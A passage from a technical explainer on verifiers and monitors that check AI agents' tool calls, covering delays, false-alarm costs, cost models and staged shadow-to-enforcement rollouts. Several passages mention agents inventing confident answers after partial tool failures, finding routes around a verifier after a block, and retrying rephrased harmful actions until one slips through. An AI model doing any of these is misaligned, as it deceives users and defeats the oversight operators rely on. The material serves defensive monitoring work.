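This is the parallel formula with the gate's time added and the waiting period in place of *w*. A shop that sends approved refunds at 5 p.m. could review them at 4:57. For a short list, even a verifier that needs several seconds per refund would cause no visible delay. Wang's reviewer was a fixed policy that ran in milliseconds, so the experiment doesn't measure the time saved with a language model, but the arithmetic suggests the saving could be much larger.

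Most of a conversational agent's actions are not known early enough to review in advance, because they depend on earlier results and the customer is already waiting. *L* is then close to zero, and the formula gives *v* + *g*, the same as synchronous checking. Reviewing a guessed action can waste work. If a quarter of the passes expire or go unused, the review service does a third more work per completed action. Wang's experiment used every pass, so its results don't include this waste.

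An early approval can also become wrong before it is used. In *Runtime Control for AI Agents*, Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues (2026) replayed 42 scripted cases, and later changes invalidated 15 approvals. Checking again before dispatch held 14 of the affected actions, but one had already taken effect, so the system had to compensate for it. ZeroGate's gate compares the pass with a local record of the policy and state, but that record may be out of date. A stricter gate that rejects a pass after any change to the order would often stop harmless refunds, as similar rules stopped harmless writes in Zheng and colleagues' database tests.

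### Slow checks, queues and deadlines

In the session of 100 actions, the average check takes 0.925 seconds, but no action experiences that delay, because most checks take 0.5 seconds and the rest take 5.5. Using the average in the parallel formula is also misleading. With two seconds of other work, max(0, 0.925 − 2) gives no delay, but each slow check holds its action for another 3.5 seconds. The 9 seconds in the earlier table come from these delays.

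The longer a session runs, the more likely it is to include a rare long delay. If 1% of checks are extremely slow and each check is independent, a session with 30 checks has a 26% chance of containing at least one slow check. *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (2026) reports that a model judge took 15.3 seconds on average, 28.3 seconds at the 95th percentile and 180 seconds at the 99th. Some calls probably hit a time limit, since 180 is such a round number. A logic solver in the same test stayed under 2.3 milliseconds at the 99th percentile, although this excludes the time to turn the agent's proposal into a formula.

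Asking several reviewers at once adds more delay, because the software has to wait for the slowest. In *Provenance-Isolated Epistemic Quorums* (2026), a single model call took a median of 15.7 seconds, with a 95th percentile of 40.8 seconds. A group of parallel calls took a median of 24.3 seconds, with a 95th percentile of 97.6 seconds. A system that needs only two matching verdicts out of three could avoid some of this delay by going ahead as soon as it has them.

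Slow checks also delay the quick ones behind them. Suppose a verifier handles one action at a time, in order, and actions arrive at random at an average rate λ. If *S* is the time a check takes, the average wait before a check even starts is

λE[*S*²] / (2(1 − λE[*S*])).

This is the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula from queueing theory. With the two-stage check from the example and about 52 checks a minute, the verifier is busy 80% of the time and the average wait is 6.1 seconds. If every check took exactly 0.925 seconds, the verifier would be just as busy, but the average wait would be only 1.9 seconds. The two-stage check has the longer wait because the formula squares *S*, which gives the few slow checks a large weight. If the verifier is busy 90% of the time, the average wait with the two-stage check rises to 13.6 seconds.

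Running many checks at once shortens a server's queue, but delays still grow quickly as the server nears capacity. In Wang's synchronous mode, going from 1 worker to 32 raised the median boundary time from 15 to 74 milliseconds and the 99th percentile from 46 to 664. A team should test a verifier at its busiest expected load. It should do the same for asynchronous shadow checks that share a model server with the agent, since they can slow the agent's calls even though no action waits for a verdict.

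A deadline limits the wait, but if it passes without a verdict, the software must either allow the action (fail open) or block it (fail closed). Shaw's system fails open by default and raises an alert, even when the policy is in enforce mode. *The Alignment Flywheel* (2026) makes the choice depend on the action's risk. It also adds a "circuit breaker", which switches the system to a reduced mode after repeated timeouts so that a failing verifier doesn't hold up everything else.

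The deadline also has to allow for the slowest stage. In the session of 100 actions, the average check takes 0.925 seconds, but every action that reaches the reasoning stage needs 5.5 seconds, so with a three-second deadline all of those would time out. If the system fails open, it would then run every action that the fast stage had flagged. The software can avoid this by keeping the fast stage's flag and blocking the action if the reasoning stage times out.

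## What false alarms cost and when blocking is worth it

Checking slows every checked action a little, whereas a false alarm affects only a few actions but can do far more harm each time. In shadow mode, someone has to spend time reading the alarm and finding out that the flagged action, such as a refund, was legitimate. Under a blocking controller, the agent has to retry or try another approach, and it may fail the task. A frustrated user may also turn the check off, which leaves every later action unprotected.

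### How many alarms are real

Anthropic published a false positive rate of 0.4% and a miss rate of 17% for auto mode. The table applies these rates to 100,000 actions.

| Share of actions that are harmful | Harmful actions flagged | Harmless actions flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 830 | 396 | 68% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 83 | 400 | 17% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 8 | 400 | 2% |

At 1 in 1,000, about five in six alarms are false. (It is a coincidence that the precision in that row equals the miss rate.)

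Security researchers knew about this problem long before AI agents existed. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) considers a small computer network that logs a million records a day, about 20 of which come from intrusions. Even a detector that catches every intrusion needs a false alarm rate as low as 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. If it catches only 70% of intrusions at the same false alarm rate, that share falls only slightly, to 58%. Axelsson concludes that the false alarm rate limits the usefulness of such a system much more than the detection rate does.

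Axelsson also cites research on industrial control rooms suggesting that most operators stop trusting an alarm system by the time half of its alarms are false. A shadow verifier with 17% precision is well past that point, since 83% of its alarms are false.

False blocks also add up over a session. If the software checks 200 harmless actions and each has an independent 0.4% chance of a false block, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.996<sup>200</sup>, or about 55%. For 50 actions it is 18%.

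False alarms are probably not independent, though. All 198 false alarms from Althoubi's command verifier came from 95 of the 482 tools, so an agent that relies on one of those tools may get several while another agent gets none. This clustering means that fewer sessions have a false block, but those that do have more of them. A retry also tends to resemble the first attempt. Auto mode ends an unattended run after three refusals in a row. If errors were independent, it would refuse all of three given harmless actions about once in 16 million cases, but an agent that keeps rephrasing one misjudged command could reach the limit quite easily.

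### What a false block does to a task

*Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) reports how false alarms affect agents that act in a physical or simulated environment. Without a guard, the agent completed 61.87% of safe tasks. With a guard that had a false positive rate of 26.76%, it completed 45.15%. When the guard also received an image from the agent's viewpoint, its false positive rate fell to 18.12% and the agent completed 50.67%.

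These figures almost exactly match what would happen if each false alarm ended a task. Reducing 61.87% by 26.76% of its value gives 45.3%, and reducing it by 18.12% gives 50.7%. The agents apparently recovered from very few false alarms.

A false block early in a task can be especially damaging. Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, tested a rule-based verifier under a policy that let agents read data but not change it. Success on harmless tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. In telecom, where such tasks rarely require changes, success stayed at about 75%. Half of the lost tasks were medical ones in which the verifier blocked the patient's registration, and most later calls then failed because the patient was not in the system.

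Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, measured the effect of interruptions more directly. On question-answering tasks, their software undid a random 20% of an agent's steps, up to three per task, and let the agent try again. Its success rate fell from 57.0% to 48.3%. When a trained critic that was good at predicting failure triggered the interruptions, the success rate fell less, to 54% at the critic's best setting. The same critic lowered a second model's success rate by at least 25.5 percentage points and, in the best case, had no effect on a third model. On these tasks, all the losses came from interruptions in the first two steps, when the agent was already on course to succeed.

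Vasudev and colleagues summarize the trade-off in a formula. If *p* is the share of tasks the agent fails by itself, *r* the share of those that interruptions rescue, and *d* the share of otherwise successful tasks that they spoil, then

change in success rate = *pr* − (1 − *p*)*d*.

Suppose an agent fails 10% of its tasks and interruptions rescue half of those. The interruptions still lower the overall success rate if they spoil more than about 5.6% of the tasks the agent would otherwise have completed. A safety verifier may be worth having even then, because its purpose is to prevent harm, but the spoiled tasks count against it.

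Blocking can also have little effect on legitimate work. *SkillGuard* (2026) describes a system that refuses any operation missing from a list of declared permissions. The system left success on harmless tasks unchanged for Claude Code and Google's coding agent Gemini CLI, and lowered it slightly for Codex. In most cases the declared permissions covered the legitimate work.

### Letting the agent try another way

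The harm from a false block depends heavily on what the agent can do next. *MirrorGuard* (2026) reports that GuardAgent, an older guard, ended the whole task whenever it detected any ambiguity and wrongly refused 22.2% of harmless tasks. Auto mode lets the agent continue after a block, so a false block usually leads only to a retry.

Some agents don't recover easily after being blocked. In a flight-booking example in *MENTOR* (2026), a rule-based verifier blocked a request for business class in 13 of 20 runs without telling the agent what to do instead. Five runs ended with no flight. *AgentGuard* (2026) reports 55 runs in which coding agents lost harmless work after the researchers added guardrails. The main remaining problem was that agents gave up on steps they could still have completed.

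Agents recover from a refusal more often when they are given a reason. In *MetaPermit* (2026), agents still completed the user's task after 50.0% of first refusals when the message specified the failed condition, compared with 34.9% when the software dropped the call silently. The share of cases with repeated refusals fell from 77% to 56%. Sankar and colleagues found a smaller effect on overall success in customer service. Their agents solved 72.7% of tasks without the verifier, 68.9% with a bare refusal and 70.9% with a refusal that included the broken rule and a hint. Only the drop to 68.9% was statistically significant. Many of these refusals were correct, so the results show how refusals in general affect task completion, not just false alarms.

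The refusal should also be obvious to the agent. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, introduced faults into 2,100 agent runs. Agents mostly admitted failure when a call was denied outright, but when the fault returned partial data, up to 38% of runs ended in a confident, invented answer. A verifier that quietly removes part of a tool's result may therefore do more damage than one that refuses the call.

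Letting an agent try again after a refusal also gives harmful actions more chances to get through. If the verifier misses 17% of harmful actions and its errors are independent, an agent that tries three versions of a harmful action has a 43% chance of getting at least one through. Limiting the number of consecutive refusals reduces this risk.

### A model for comparing blocking with a shadow alarm

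*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes a dilemma that also applies to agents: acting on every alarm is expensive when most are false, but ignoring alarms makes the system useless. A simple model can show which cost is larger. It is a simplification for illustration and does not come from a published study. It compares a blocking controller with an asynchronous shadow verifier whose alarms a person reviews, and it uses these quantities:

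- π is the share of actions that are harmful (*h* in the precision formula).
- *R* is the detection rate, or 1 minus the miss rate.
- *H* is the average harm from a harmful action.
- ρ is the share of that harm that people can still recover after a shadow alarm.
- *F* is the false positive rate.
- *C* is the cost of a false block, and *a* the cost of reviewing a false alarm in shadow mode.
- τ is the delay from blocking in seconds, and *c* its cost per second.

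An action is both harmful and flagged with probability π*R*. In shadow mode, such an action runs anyway, and the loss after recovery is *H*(1 − ρ). Blocking prevents this loss, saving an average of π*RH*(1 − ρ) per action.

An action is harmless but flagged with probability (1 − π)*F*. Blocking then costs *C*, and the shadow alarm costs *a*, so blocking costs an extra (1 − π)*F*(*C* − *a*). It also delays every action, at a cost of *c*τ. Missed harmful actions run in both arrangements, so they cancel out. The gain from blocking, per action, is therefore

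π*RH*(1 − ρ) − (1 − π)*F*(*C* − *a*) − *c*τ.

This assumes that the verifier makes the same errors in both arrangements, that nobody reviews the blocked actions, and that an agent doesn't cause the same harm by another route after a refusal.

This example uses Anthropic's error rates, *R* = 0.83 and *F* = 0.004. The other inputs are invented: π = 0.001, *H* = $500, *C* = $2, *a* = $0.50 and *c*τ = $0.02, about the cost of one second of waiting for someone who earns $72 an hour. If none of the harm is recoverable, blocking prevents 41.5 cents of harm per action. The false blocks cost 0.6 cents and the delay costs 2 cents, so the gain is about 39 cents.

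The middle row of the next table uses these inputs. The other rows multiply or divide the expected harm per action, π*H*, by ten.

| Expected harm per action | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.9 | ρ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5.00 | +$4.12 | +$0.39 | +$0.016 |
| $0.50 | +$0.39 | +$0.016 | −$0.022 |
| $0.05 | +$0.016 | −$0.022 | −$0.026 |

In the middle row, blocking stops being worthwhile once people can recover about 94% of the harm. Blocking may therefore be worthwhile for some actions and not others, even when they pass through the same verifier. Nobody can recover a disclosed secret, so its ρ is close to 0. A refund pending until tomorrow has a ρ close to 1 if someone reads the alarm today. Railway added a 48-hour delay to deletions after the PocketOS incident, which also raises ρ and weakens the case for blocking them.

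Blocking can be worthwhile even when its precision is low. With ρ = 0 and *H* = $500, it breaks even when about 1 action in 16,000 is harmful. At that rate, only 1.3% of blocks are correct, and most of the cost comes from the delay, because each false block costs only $1.50 more than a shadow alarm.

Low precision can do more damage in shadow mode, because ρ then depends on someone reading the alarm in time. Suppose 1 action in 10,000 is harmful and attentive reviewers could recover 90% of the harm. Blocking is then 2.2 cents per action worse than shadow alarms. But 98% of those alarms are false, so Axelsson would expect the reviewers to start ignoring them. If they do, ρ and *a* both fall to zero, and blocking is about 1.4 cents per action better.

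The $2 for a false block also hides a lot. If a retry costs *t*, the task is worth *V*, and the agent recovers from a share *q* of false blocks, then

*C* = *t* + (1 − *q*)*V*.

With a ten-cent retry and a $10 task, a false block costs *C* = $2 if the agent recovers 81% of the time. If every false block ended the task, *C* would be $10.10. At ρ = 0.9, that higher cost would turn the gain of 1.6 cents into a loss of 1.7 cents.

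False blocks can cost even more when they lead users to turn the check off. Suppose one false block in 100 leads a user to disable the check for the next 1,000 actions. If blocking was gaining 39 cents per action, the user loses about $390 each time this happens. That adds about $3.90 to the average cost of a false block, nearly twice the original $2.

### The least certain inputs

The share of harmful actions and the harm they do are the hardest inputs to estimate, and a tenfold error in either moves the result by one row in the table.

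Harmful actions may be too rare for a team to estimate their share precisely. Suppose a team reviews 10,000 actions from its shadow log and finds no harmful ones. The true share could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, the upper limit at 95% confidence. With *H* = $500 and ρ = 0, the effect of blocking could then be anywhere from a loss of 2.6 cents per action to a gain of almost 10 cents.

Whether blocking is worth it also depends on what counts as harm. Sankar and colleagues replayed 1,390 unguarded customer-service runs and found at least 33 tool calls that broke the formal policy and changed something. For example, an agent might change a customer's phone line before confirming who the customer is. If the customer is genuine, the call broke a rule but probably cost the company nothing.

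Average harm is difficult to estimate because a few disasters can account for most of it. If 99 in 100 harmful actions cost $10 and the other costs $49,000, the average is about $500. A team that has seen 100 harmful actions has a 37% chance of having seen no disaster, and would then estimate *H* at $10. With π = 0.001 and ρ = 0, the team would calculate that blocking loses 1.8 cents per action, when it actually gains 39 cents.

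It therefore makes sense to estimate harm separately for each type of action. A refund limit caps the loss from one refund, but the loss from deleting a production database has no obvious limit. For actions like the deletion, a team would do better to calculate how large the harm must be for blocking to be worth it. With ρ = 0 and the other inputs unchanged, that threshold is about $31 if 1 action in 1,000 is harmful, and about $3,100 if 1 in 100,000 is.

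A false positive rate measured under one set of test conditions may not hold under another. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) gave language-model judges 379 harmless actions. One recorded version of Claude Sonnet raised 6 false alarms in one round of testing and 76 in another, on the same actions but under different test conditions.

### Several checks in a row

If an action has to pass several checks and any one of them can block it, false blocks accumulate. With independent errors, the combined false positive rate is

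1 − ∏<sub>i</sub>(1 − *F*<sub>i</sub>).

Three independent checks that each wrongly block 0.4% of harmless actions together block about 1.2% of them. Over 200 harmless actions, the chance of at least one false block rises from 55% with one check to 91% with all three.

A harmful action gets through only if every check misses it, so how much an extra check helps depends on whether it makes different mistakes from the others. Yang tested this on 560 harmful actions, counting a referral to a person as a catch. Two model judges, Claude Haiku and Claude Opus, each missed 59. If their errors had been independent, they would have both missed about 6 of the same actions, but they both missed 29. A set of text-matching rules missed 75, but Opus missed only 7 of those.

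Adding Haiku to Opus as a second judge catches 30 more of the 560 harmful actions, which is worth about 2.7 cents per action under the cost model with the inputs above. On the harmless actions, Opus raised 16 false alarms and Haiku 18, so Haiku adds between 2 and 18 new ones, depending on the overlap. At $2 each, these cost between 1 and 9.5 cents per action. If the judges run one after the other, the extra delay adds two cents per action, making the second judge a small loss even with only 2 new false alarms. Yang's harmless actions were written for testing, and ordinary traffic would probably cause fewer false alarms.

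Checks can also interfere with one another, which the formula ignores. *DefenseComposer* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) combined defences against hostile instructions in web pages and files. The agent completed 80.0% of harmless tasks with no defences, but only 5.0% (2 of 40) with one particular stack of four. Only 6 of the 38 failures matched a failure that one of the defences caused by itself. Another 18 appeared only when the defences' restrictions were combined, and in 12, one defence had changed or removed information that another needed. For example, one defence added marker characters to text from outside sources, including a file's ID number, and the agent then asked for a file that did not exist.

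Only one of those four defences checks proposed actions, so the result is weak evidence of how often a stack of action verifiers would fail. It does show that a low attack success rate can be misleading. The four-defence stack stopped every attack in the main test, largely because the agent could hardly do anything. A stack of two defences let through 0.4% of attacks and completed 77.5% of harmless tasks. Each stack let through 8% of the attacks designed for it.

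A controller can limit false blocks by letting a single failed check raise a risk score without blocking anything. *CivicShield* (2026) models this for a government chatbot with seven layers of checks. If any layer could refuse a question on its own, the estimated false refusal rate would be 7.8%. Letting layers add to a score instead brings the estimate below 3%. Both figures are calculated from assumed error rates, not measured.

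The disadvantage of requiring both checks to object before blocking is that a harmful action gets through if only one recognizes it. In Yang's test, the rules and Opus together missed 7 of the 560 harmful actions when either could block, but would have missed 127 if both had to object.

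## Moving a check from shadow mode to enforcement

Whether blocking is worth it depends on error rates that nobody knows precisely for a new verifier. A team can measure them in stages and give the verifier more power to stop actions as the evidence improves. For the shop's refund verifier, the stages might look like this:

| Stage | What happens to a flagged refund | What the shop can learn |
|---|---|---|
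| Offline tests | Nothing, because it comes from a recording or a test writer | Whether the verifier catches known cases |
| Shadow mode | The shop pays it and logs the verdict | How many false alarms real traffic causes |
| Limited enforcement | The software blocks it in a small share of sessions | How agents and customers respond to refusals |
| Full enforcement | The software blocks it everywhere | Whether the error rates stay the same over time |

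If the verifier causes problems while blocking, the shop can return it to shadow mode. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends a similar order for controllers that learn by trial and error, deploying them fully only after the team has tested its rollback and monitoring.

A team can limit enforcement to some verdicts instead of some sessions. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues suggest starting with unambiguous denials and narrow, low-risk approvals, while people still review consequential actions. They also recommend keeping the same log format and rule-set fingerprints in both modes, so that the team doesn't lose the history that justified the switch.

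Wang (2026), in *CAVA*, proposes more steps between logging and blocking. CAVA gives each action an identifier based on its meaning, so uploading code has the same identifier whether the agent runs the command directly or wraps it in another one. A company would move through six levels:

1. *Observe*: CAVA records actions without blocking them.
2. *Warn*: operators also receive warnings about risks and gaps in coverage.
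3. *Approval gate*: high-impact actions wait for an approval tied to the identifier.
4. *Dual control*: two people must approve the most sensitive actions, such as payments.
5. *Quarantine*: CAVA restricts or blocks high-impact actions if, for example, required records are incomplete.
6. *External assurance*: the company exports selected records for auditors or partners.

Wang reports no live operating data for these levels. CAVA's hook for a coding agent still runs in observe mode, and its perfect benchmark scores come from cases Wang wrote.

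### Rollouts at Uber and PayPal

Two large companies have used staged rollouts in production, although neither example involves checking an agent's tool calls. Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Guardrail*, describe a check on Uber's customer-facing agents. A language model compares each user message and each final reply with lists of what the agent is and isn't meant to do. An update to those lists goes through five stages:

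1. Developers edit a copy of the lists while the current version stays in force.
2. The new version has to meet preset thresholds on three sets of examples: clear-cut cases, attacks and borderline cases, and samples of production traffic.
3. An independent reviewer approves it.
4. It runs in shadow mode on a sample of live traffic, and analysts examine its disagreements with the current version.
5. It starts blocking in a limited rollout, then takes over completely. If the results get worse, Uber stops the rollout and keeps or restores the previous version.

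The same frozen copy goes through stages 2 to 5, so Uber enforces exactly what it tested. Developers can't use the examples that prompted a change as evidence that the change works. Near-duplicates and variants of one attack stay in the same group, because otherwise a new version could pass just because its developers had studied a close copy of a test example.

Offline tests can rule out changes that sound sensible. On Pal and colleagues' benchmark, adding a list of forbidden requests to the list of permitted ones lowered the miss rate from 4.7% to 2.0% but raised the false positive rate from 3.6% to 8.2%. They report a false positive rate below 1% and a miss rate below 2% in production, but don't say how many labeled messages these rates are based on, so it is hard to tell how precise they are.

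*Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues, 2026) describes the gateway that controls which AI models PayPal's developers and applications can use and how much they can spend. The gateway always tracks usage and has a separate switch for enforcement. New limits start in shadow mode or in a pilot with a few small groups. Each pilot has its own switch, with the settings "off", "shadow" and "authoritative".

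Enforcing a new spending limit right away would be risky because the limit also counts money that people have already spent. If PayPal introduced a monthly limit of $200 on the 20th, the gateway would immediately block everyone who had already spent $200 that month. An administrator can first test the draft rule against the month's recorded usage to see how many people it would block.

PayPal's version of shadow mode also shows users how close they are to a limit. Some may spend less as a result, which would reduce the number of would-be blocks in the log. But users see the same information under enforcement, so the log may still be a fair estimate of how many blocks to expect.

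As of September 2026, the gateway served more than 12,000 developers and handled millions of requests a day. Sasidharan and colleagues' account shows that a shadow-first rollout is practical at this scale, but not how many mistakes it prevents, because they don't report how often the gateway wrongly blocks a request.

### A rollout with rules fixed in advance

The people who build a verifier often also decide whether it is ready. They may be eager to see it in use or worried about false alarms, and either feeling can affect how they interpret a shadow log. To counter this, Wu (2026), in *Mechanizing the User's Eye*, used *preregistration*, the practice in experimental science of writing down the rules for a decision before looking at the data.

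Wu's check examines finished output, such as a nightly report, rather than pending actions, so it can't block anything. "Enforcement" here means that its verdicts affect a quality score and alert a person. The case is useful evidence about how to move a check from shadow mode to enforcement, but not about how well blocking works.

The check looks for errors that a language model has turned into believable text. In one incident, a model turned an error page into an analysis of a "platform crisis". Five fixed tests run first, and a language model judges the text only if one of them flags it. Offline, the fixed tests caught all six known cases and raised no false alarms on four sound texts. They missed all four cases of types they weren't designed to catch.

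Before reading the shadow data, Wu set three criteria for turning enforcement on:

- No recurring pattern of false alarms remains unfixed.
- The check has either found at least one real problem or produced no verdicts at all.
- Days without problems require almost no calls to the language model.

In the first production run, the test for repeated filler text raised a false alarm on star ratings that about ten sources legitimately repeat. The same alarm would have come back every day. Wu fixed the test that day, before the official shadow period began, and the check then ran for 26 days without a verdict.

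That met the criteria, so Wu turned enforcement on in late July 2026. While preparing the switch, Wu found that the program never loaded the file containing the setting, so changing it to "on" would have left the check in shadow mode. The check's automated tests had also been writing fake failures into the production record for about two months.

Even after these repairs, enforcement had no effect on the first day, because the software added the check's verdicts to the list of problems only after it had prepared the input for scoring. The verdicts could not affect the score, although the report labeled them as doing so. An audit found the mistake that day. The scores alone could not have revealed it, because a disconnected check produces the same scores as a working check that finds no problems.

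Wu planned to observe enforcement for 14 days, but the rules excluded the first day and a computer shutdown eliminated another, leaving 12. The check produced no verdicts on those days. With no flags, precision is zero divided by zero. Wu had committed in advance to reporting a quiet period as an absence of evidence, and so reported precision as undefined rather than perfect.

The procedure was slightly weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. On July 31, Wu finalized the rules for analyzing the enforcement period, before reading the data but five days after the period had begun.

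By October 5, Wu had counted another 56 days of enforcement without a verdict. But on August 18, during that period, a person reading a nightly report noticed two misleading labels about the reliability of sources. None of the five tests could have detected them, so Wu added a sixth that day.

### What a quiet log proves

If a check has a probability *p* of raising a false alarm in each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of no false alarms in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

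*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup> ≈ 3/*n*.

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the approximation 3/*n*, known as the rule of three, for medical studies with more than 30 participants. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* recommends a formula that also works for other confidence levels. At 99% confidence, for example, the 3 becomes about 4.6.

For Wu's 26 quiet days, the exact upper bound on the false-alarm rate is 10.9% per day, so the shadow period can't rule out about three false alarms a month. For the 12 days of enforcement, the bound is 22% per day.

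A verifier that judges individual actions can collect evidence much faster. The table gives the approximate number of harmless actions a team needs in order to show, with 95% confidence, that the false positive rate is below a given level.

| False positive rate to rule out | No false alarms | One false alarm | Three false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 475 | 775 |
| 0.4% | 750 | 1,185 | 1,940 |
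| 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,745 | 7,755 |

These numbers assume independent errors, but false alarms tend to cluster, as they did in Althoubi's test of shell commands. If 3,000 actions come from 60 sessions, the log may in the worst case provide only as much evidence as 60 independent trials, raising the bound from 0.1% to about 5%.

After a fix, the count has to start again because the earlier results came from a different version of the verifier. But a team that keeps restarting until a run has no false alarms may eventually succeed by luck. If the true false-alarm rate stays at 0.1%, each run of 3,000 harmless actions has a 5% chance of producing none, and the chance of at least one such run in ten is 40%. A team should therefore decide beforehand how long the test will be and how many attempts it will allow.

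### Planted cases for rare harms

A log with no flagged actions provides even less evidence about misses. By the same rule, to show that the miss rate is below 10%, a team needs the verifier to catch about 30 harmful actions without missing any. If 1 action in 1,000 is harmful, collecting 30 takes about 30,000 actions, and reviewers have to find any harmful ones the verifier let through. Wu acknowledges that the 12 days without a flag could mean either that there was nothing to catch or that the check can't catch anything.

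The practical solution is to plant harmful cases. In shadow mode, the shop can give the verifier an invented proposal for a $900 refund without sending it to the payment service. Under enforcement, it can send the proposal through the whole system but use a test account, so no real money moves if the verifier misses it. The enforcement test also checks whether a "block" verdict stops the call. A similar test would have exposed the disconnected check in Wu's system.

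Wu also tested whether each detector was needed by switching it off and checking whether the known case it was supposed to catch got through. All six cases did. Wu had a good reason to test this, since the same system had once spent months running 67 checks that contained only empty commands.

Catching planted cases is weaker evidence if the verifier's designers chose them. Wu's detectors caught all six cases they were built from but missed all four new kinds of error. Even if the six had been a random sample of future errors, catching them all would be consistent with a miss rate of up to 39%. It therefore helps to have people who haven't seen the rules write some of the cases. Planted cases also can't be used to measure how common harm is in real traffic, because the team chooses how many to plant.

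### Adjusting a threshold with a statistical guarantee

The result of a fixed test period can become outdated because traffic and agents keep changing. In *Conformal Selective Acting*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) describe a way to adjust a threshold continuously while limiting the share of released outputs that are wrong. They designed it for specialist language models, such as one that answers clinical questions in a hospital. The software gives each answer a risk score and releases it if the score is at or below the threshold. An exact test, such as a rule about drug doses, determines whether the answer was acceptable.

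Suppose the hospital allows at most α = 5% of released answers to fail the test. For each of 15 possible thresholds, the method keeps a number that works like a gambler's balance and starts at 1. Whenever a threshold would release an answer, the method multiplies that threshold's balance by

- 1 + λα if the answer passes the test, or
- 1 − λ(1 − α) if it fails,

where λ is the size of the bet. With λ = 0.5, a pass multiplies the balance by 1.025 and a failure by 0.525. If the true failure rate at a threshold is 5% or more, the balance doesn't grow on average, and the probability that it ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. A very high balance is therefore strong evidence that the threshold is safe. The method uses the loosest threshold with a high enough balance, and releases nothing until there is one.

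With δ = 5% spread across 15 thresholds, Khosravi and Huo's formula requires a balance of 600. If λ is fixed at 0.5, reaching that balance takes 260 passes in a row, and each failure adds about 26 to the number of passes needed. The actual method adjusts λ based on the results so far.

The resulting guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − 2δ. The failure rate among released answers stays below α plus a margin, which shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of released answers. Because this holds at all times simultaneously, the hospital can look at the results whenever it likes without weakening the guarantee. It depends on four assumptions:

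- The software fixes the model and the scoring method before it learns whether the current answer passed, and updates them only between answers.
- Loosening the threshold never lowers the failure rate. Khosravi and Huo calibrate the scores on separate data to achieve this.
- Safe thresholds stay safe, or change only within a known limit. Otherwise the method has to restart periodically, and each restart costs about 100 to 400 answers.
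- The exact test measures what the hospital cares about. The guarantee doesn't cover other harms, and the method doesn't yet allow for a language model as an imperfect judge.

In 480 test streams from eight benchmarks, the method never exceeded the permitted failure rate. At the limits the researchers highlight, it released about 53% of answers on average. They also reordered the data in 16 ways to simulate difficult changes. The method stayed within the limit every time, but in 9 cases it released no answers.

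The shop could use this method for refunds if it can eventually find out whether each refund was correct. The method would limit the share of wrong refunds among those the shop pays. It is less practical for rare disasters, because the same calculation requires about 12,800 passes in a row when the limit is 0.1% instead of 5%.

The method also needs information about withheld actions. The hospital can apply its dosage rule to an answer it never released, but at the shop, a person would have to judge a blocked refund from the record. If the shop examines only the refunds it paid, the guarantee still holds, but the method can't justify a looser threshold. Khosravi and Huo prove that a random sample is enough, although approving a threshold can take up to ten times as long when the sample is 10% of cases.

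### What changes when blocking starts

A refusal changes what the agent does next, so error rates from shadow mode may no longer apply. *Influence Is Not Authority* (2026) reports an experiment that compared results with a defence on and off, using 70 runs in each condition. In the "conflict" condition, the defence reduced unauthorized outcomes from 17 to 2, and successful tasks rose from 40 to 46. In the "clean" condition, there were no unauthorized outcomes with or without the defence, but successful tasks fell from 46 to 39. The runs covered only 14 different tasks, so the changes in task success could be due to chance. Still, a team that measured only the harm prevented could overlook a loss of ordinary work.

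Verifier failures also become more serious under enforcement. When PayPal's gateway hits an error while evaluating a spending rule, it only logs the error in shadow mode, but it denies the request under enforcement. A fail-closed verifier that crashes on 0.5% of actions will stop those actions even if all its verdicts are correct, so the shop should include crashes when it uses its shadow log to predict blocks.

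A route that bypasses the verifier leaves a gap in the shadow log, but under enforcement it lets harmful actions through. An agent whose action is blocked may also find that route while looking for another way to finish its task. Before turning on enforcement, the shop should look for such routes by comparing the payment service's records with the verifier's log. Wang recommends disclosing when a platform lets outside software observe actions but not stop them, so that nobody mistakes the log for protection.

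The team should also confirm that the switch to enforcement worked. PayPal's gateway shows the saved version of a rule separately from the version in force, so an administrator can see when a change takes effect. The team can test this more directly by submitting a test refund that the check should block.

### Measuring errors after the switch

Once the check starts blocking refunds, reviewers can no longer see how the blocked ones would have turned out, but they can still judge a random sample of them from the records and estimate how many were legitimate. Complaints help too, but they are a biased sample because some customers with a good case will give up.

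People also have to review actions that the verifier allowed, to find any it should have blocked. Uber selects cases for this review with a stronger language model, which receives the conversation and the rules but not the original verdict. People then judge the cases where the two models disagree, along with a sample of those where they agree, since both models can make the same mistake. Pal and colleagues point out that disagreement alone isn't an error rate. The same applies when a new version runs in shadow mode beside the one in force, because either could be wrong.

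The shop can let a small random share of flagged actions run anyway if those actions are cheap or reversible, but this would be a bad way to test a verifier that blocks database deletions. Suppose the verifier flags 200 refunds of under $50 in a month, and the shop pays a random 10 of them. If 8 turn out to be legitimate, the shop can estimate that about 160 of the 200 flags were false alarms. The estimate is rough, with a 95% interval of about 89 to 195, but the two wrong payments cost less than $100.

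Random exceptions show whether individual flags were correct, but not how refusals affect the rest of a session. To measure that, the shop can leave enforcement off in a small random share of low-risk sessions and compare total losses and completed tasks. If refused customers often return the next day, it should randomize by customer instead of by session.

Before the switch, the shop should also decide what would make it return to shadow mode. For example, it could turn enforcement off if reviewers find five or more false blocks in the first 1,000 harmless actions. A check that wrongly blocks 1% of harmless actions on average has a 97% chance of reaching that limit, while one that wrongly blocks 0.1% has a 0.4% chance. A single severe incident may justify going back sooner.

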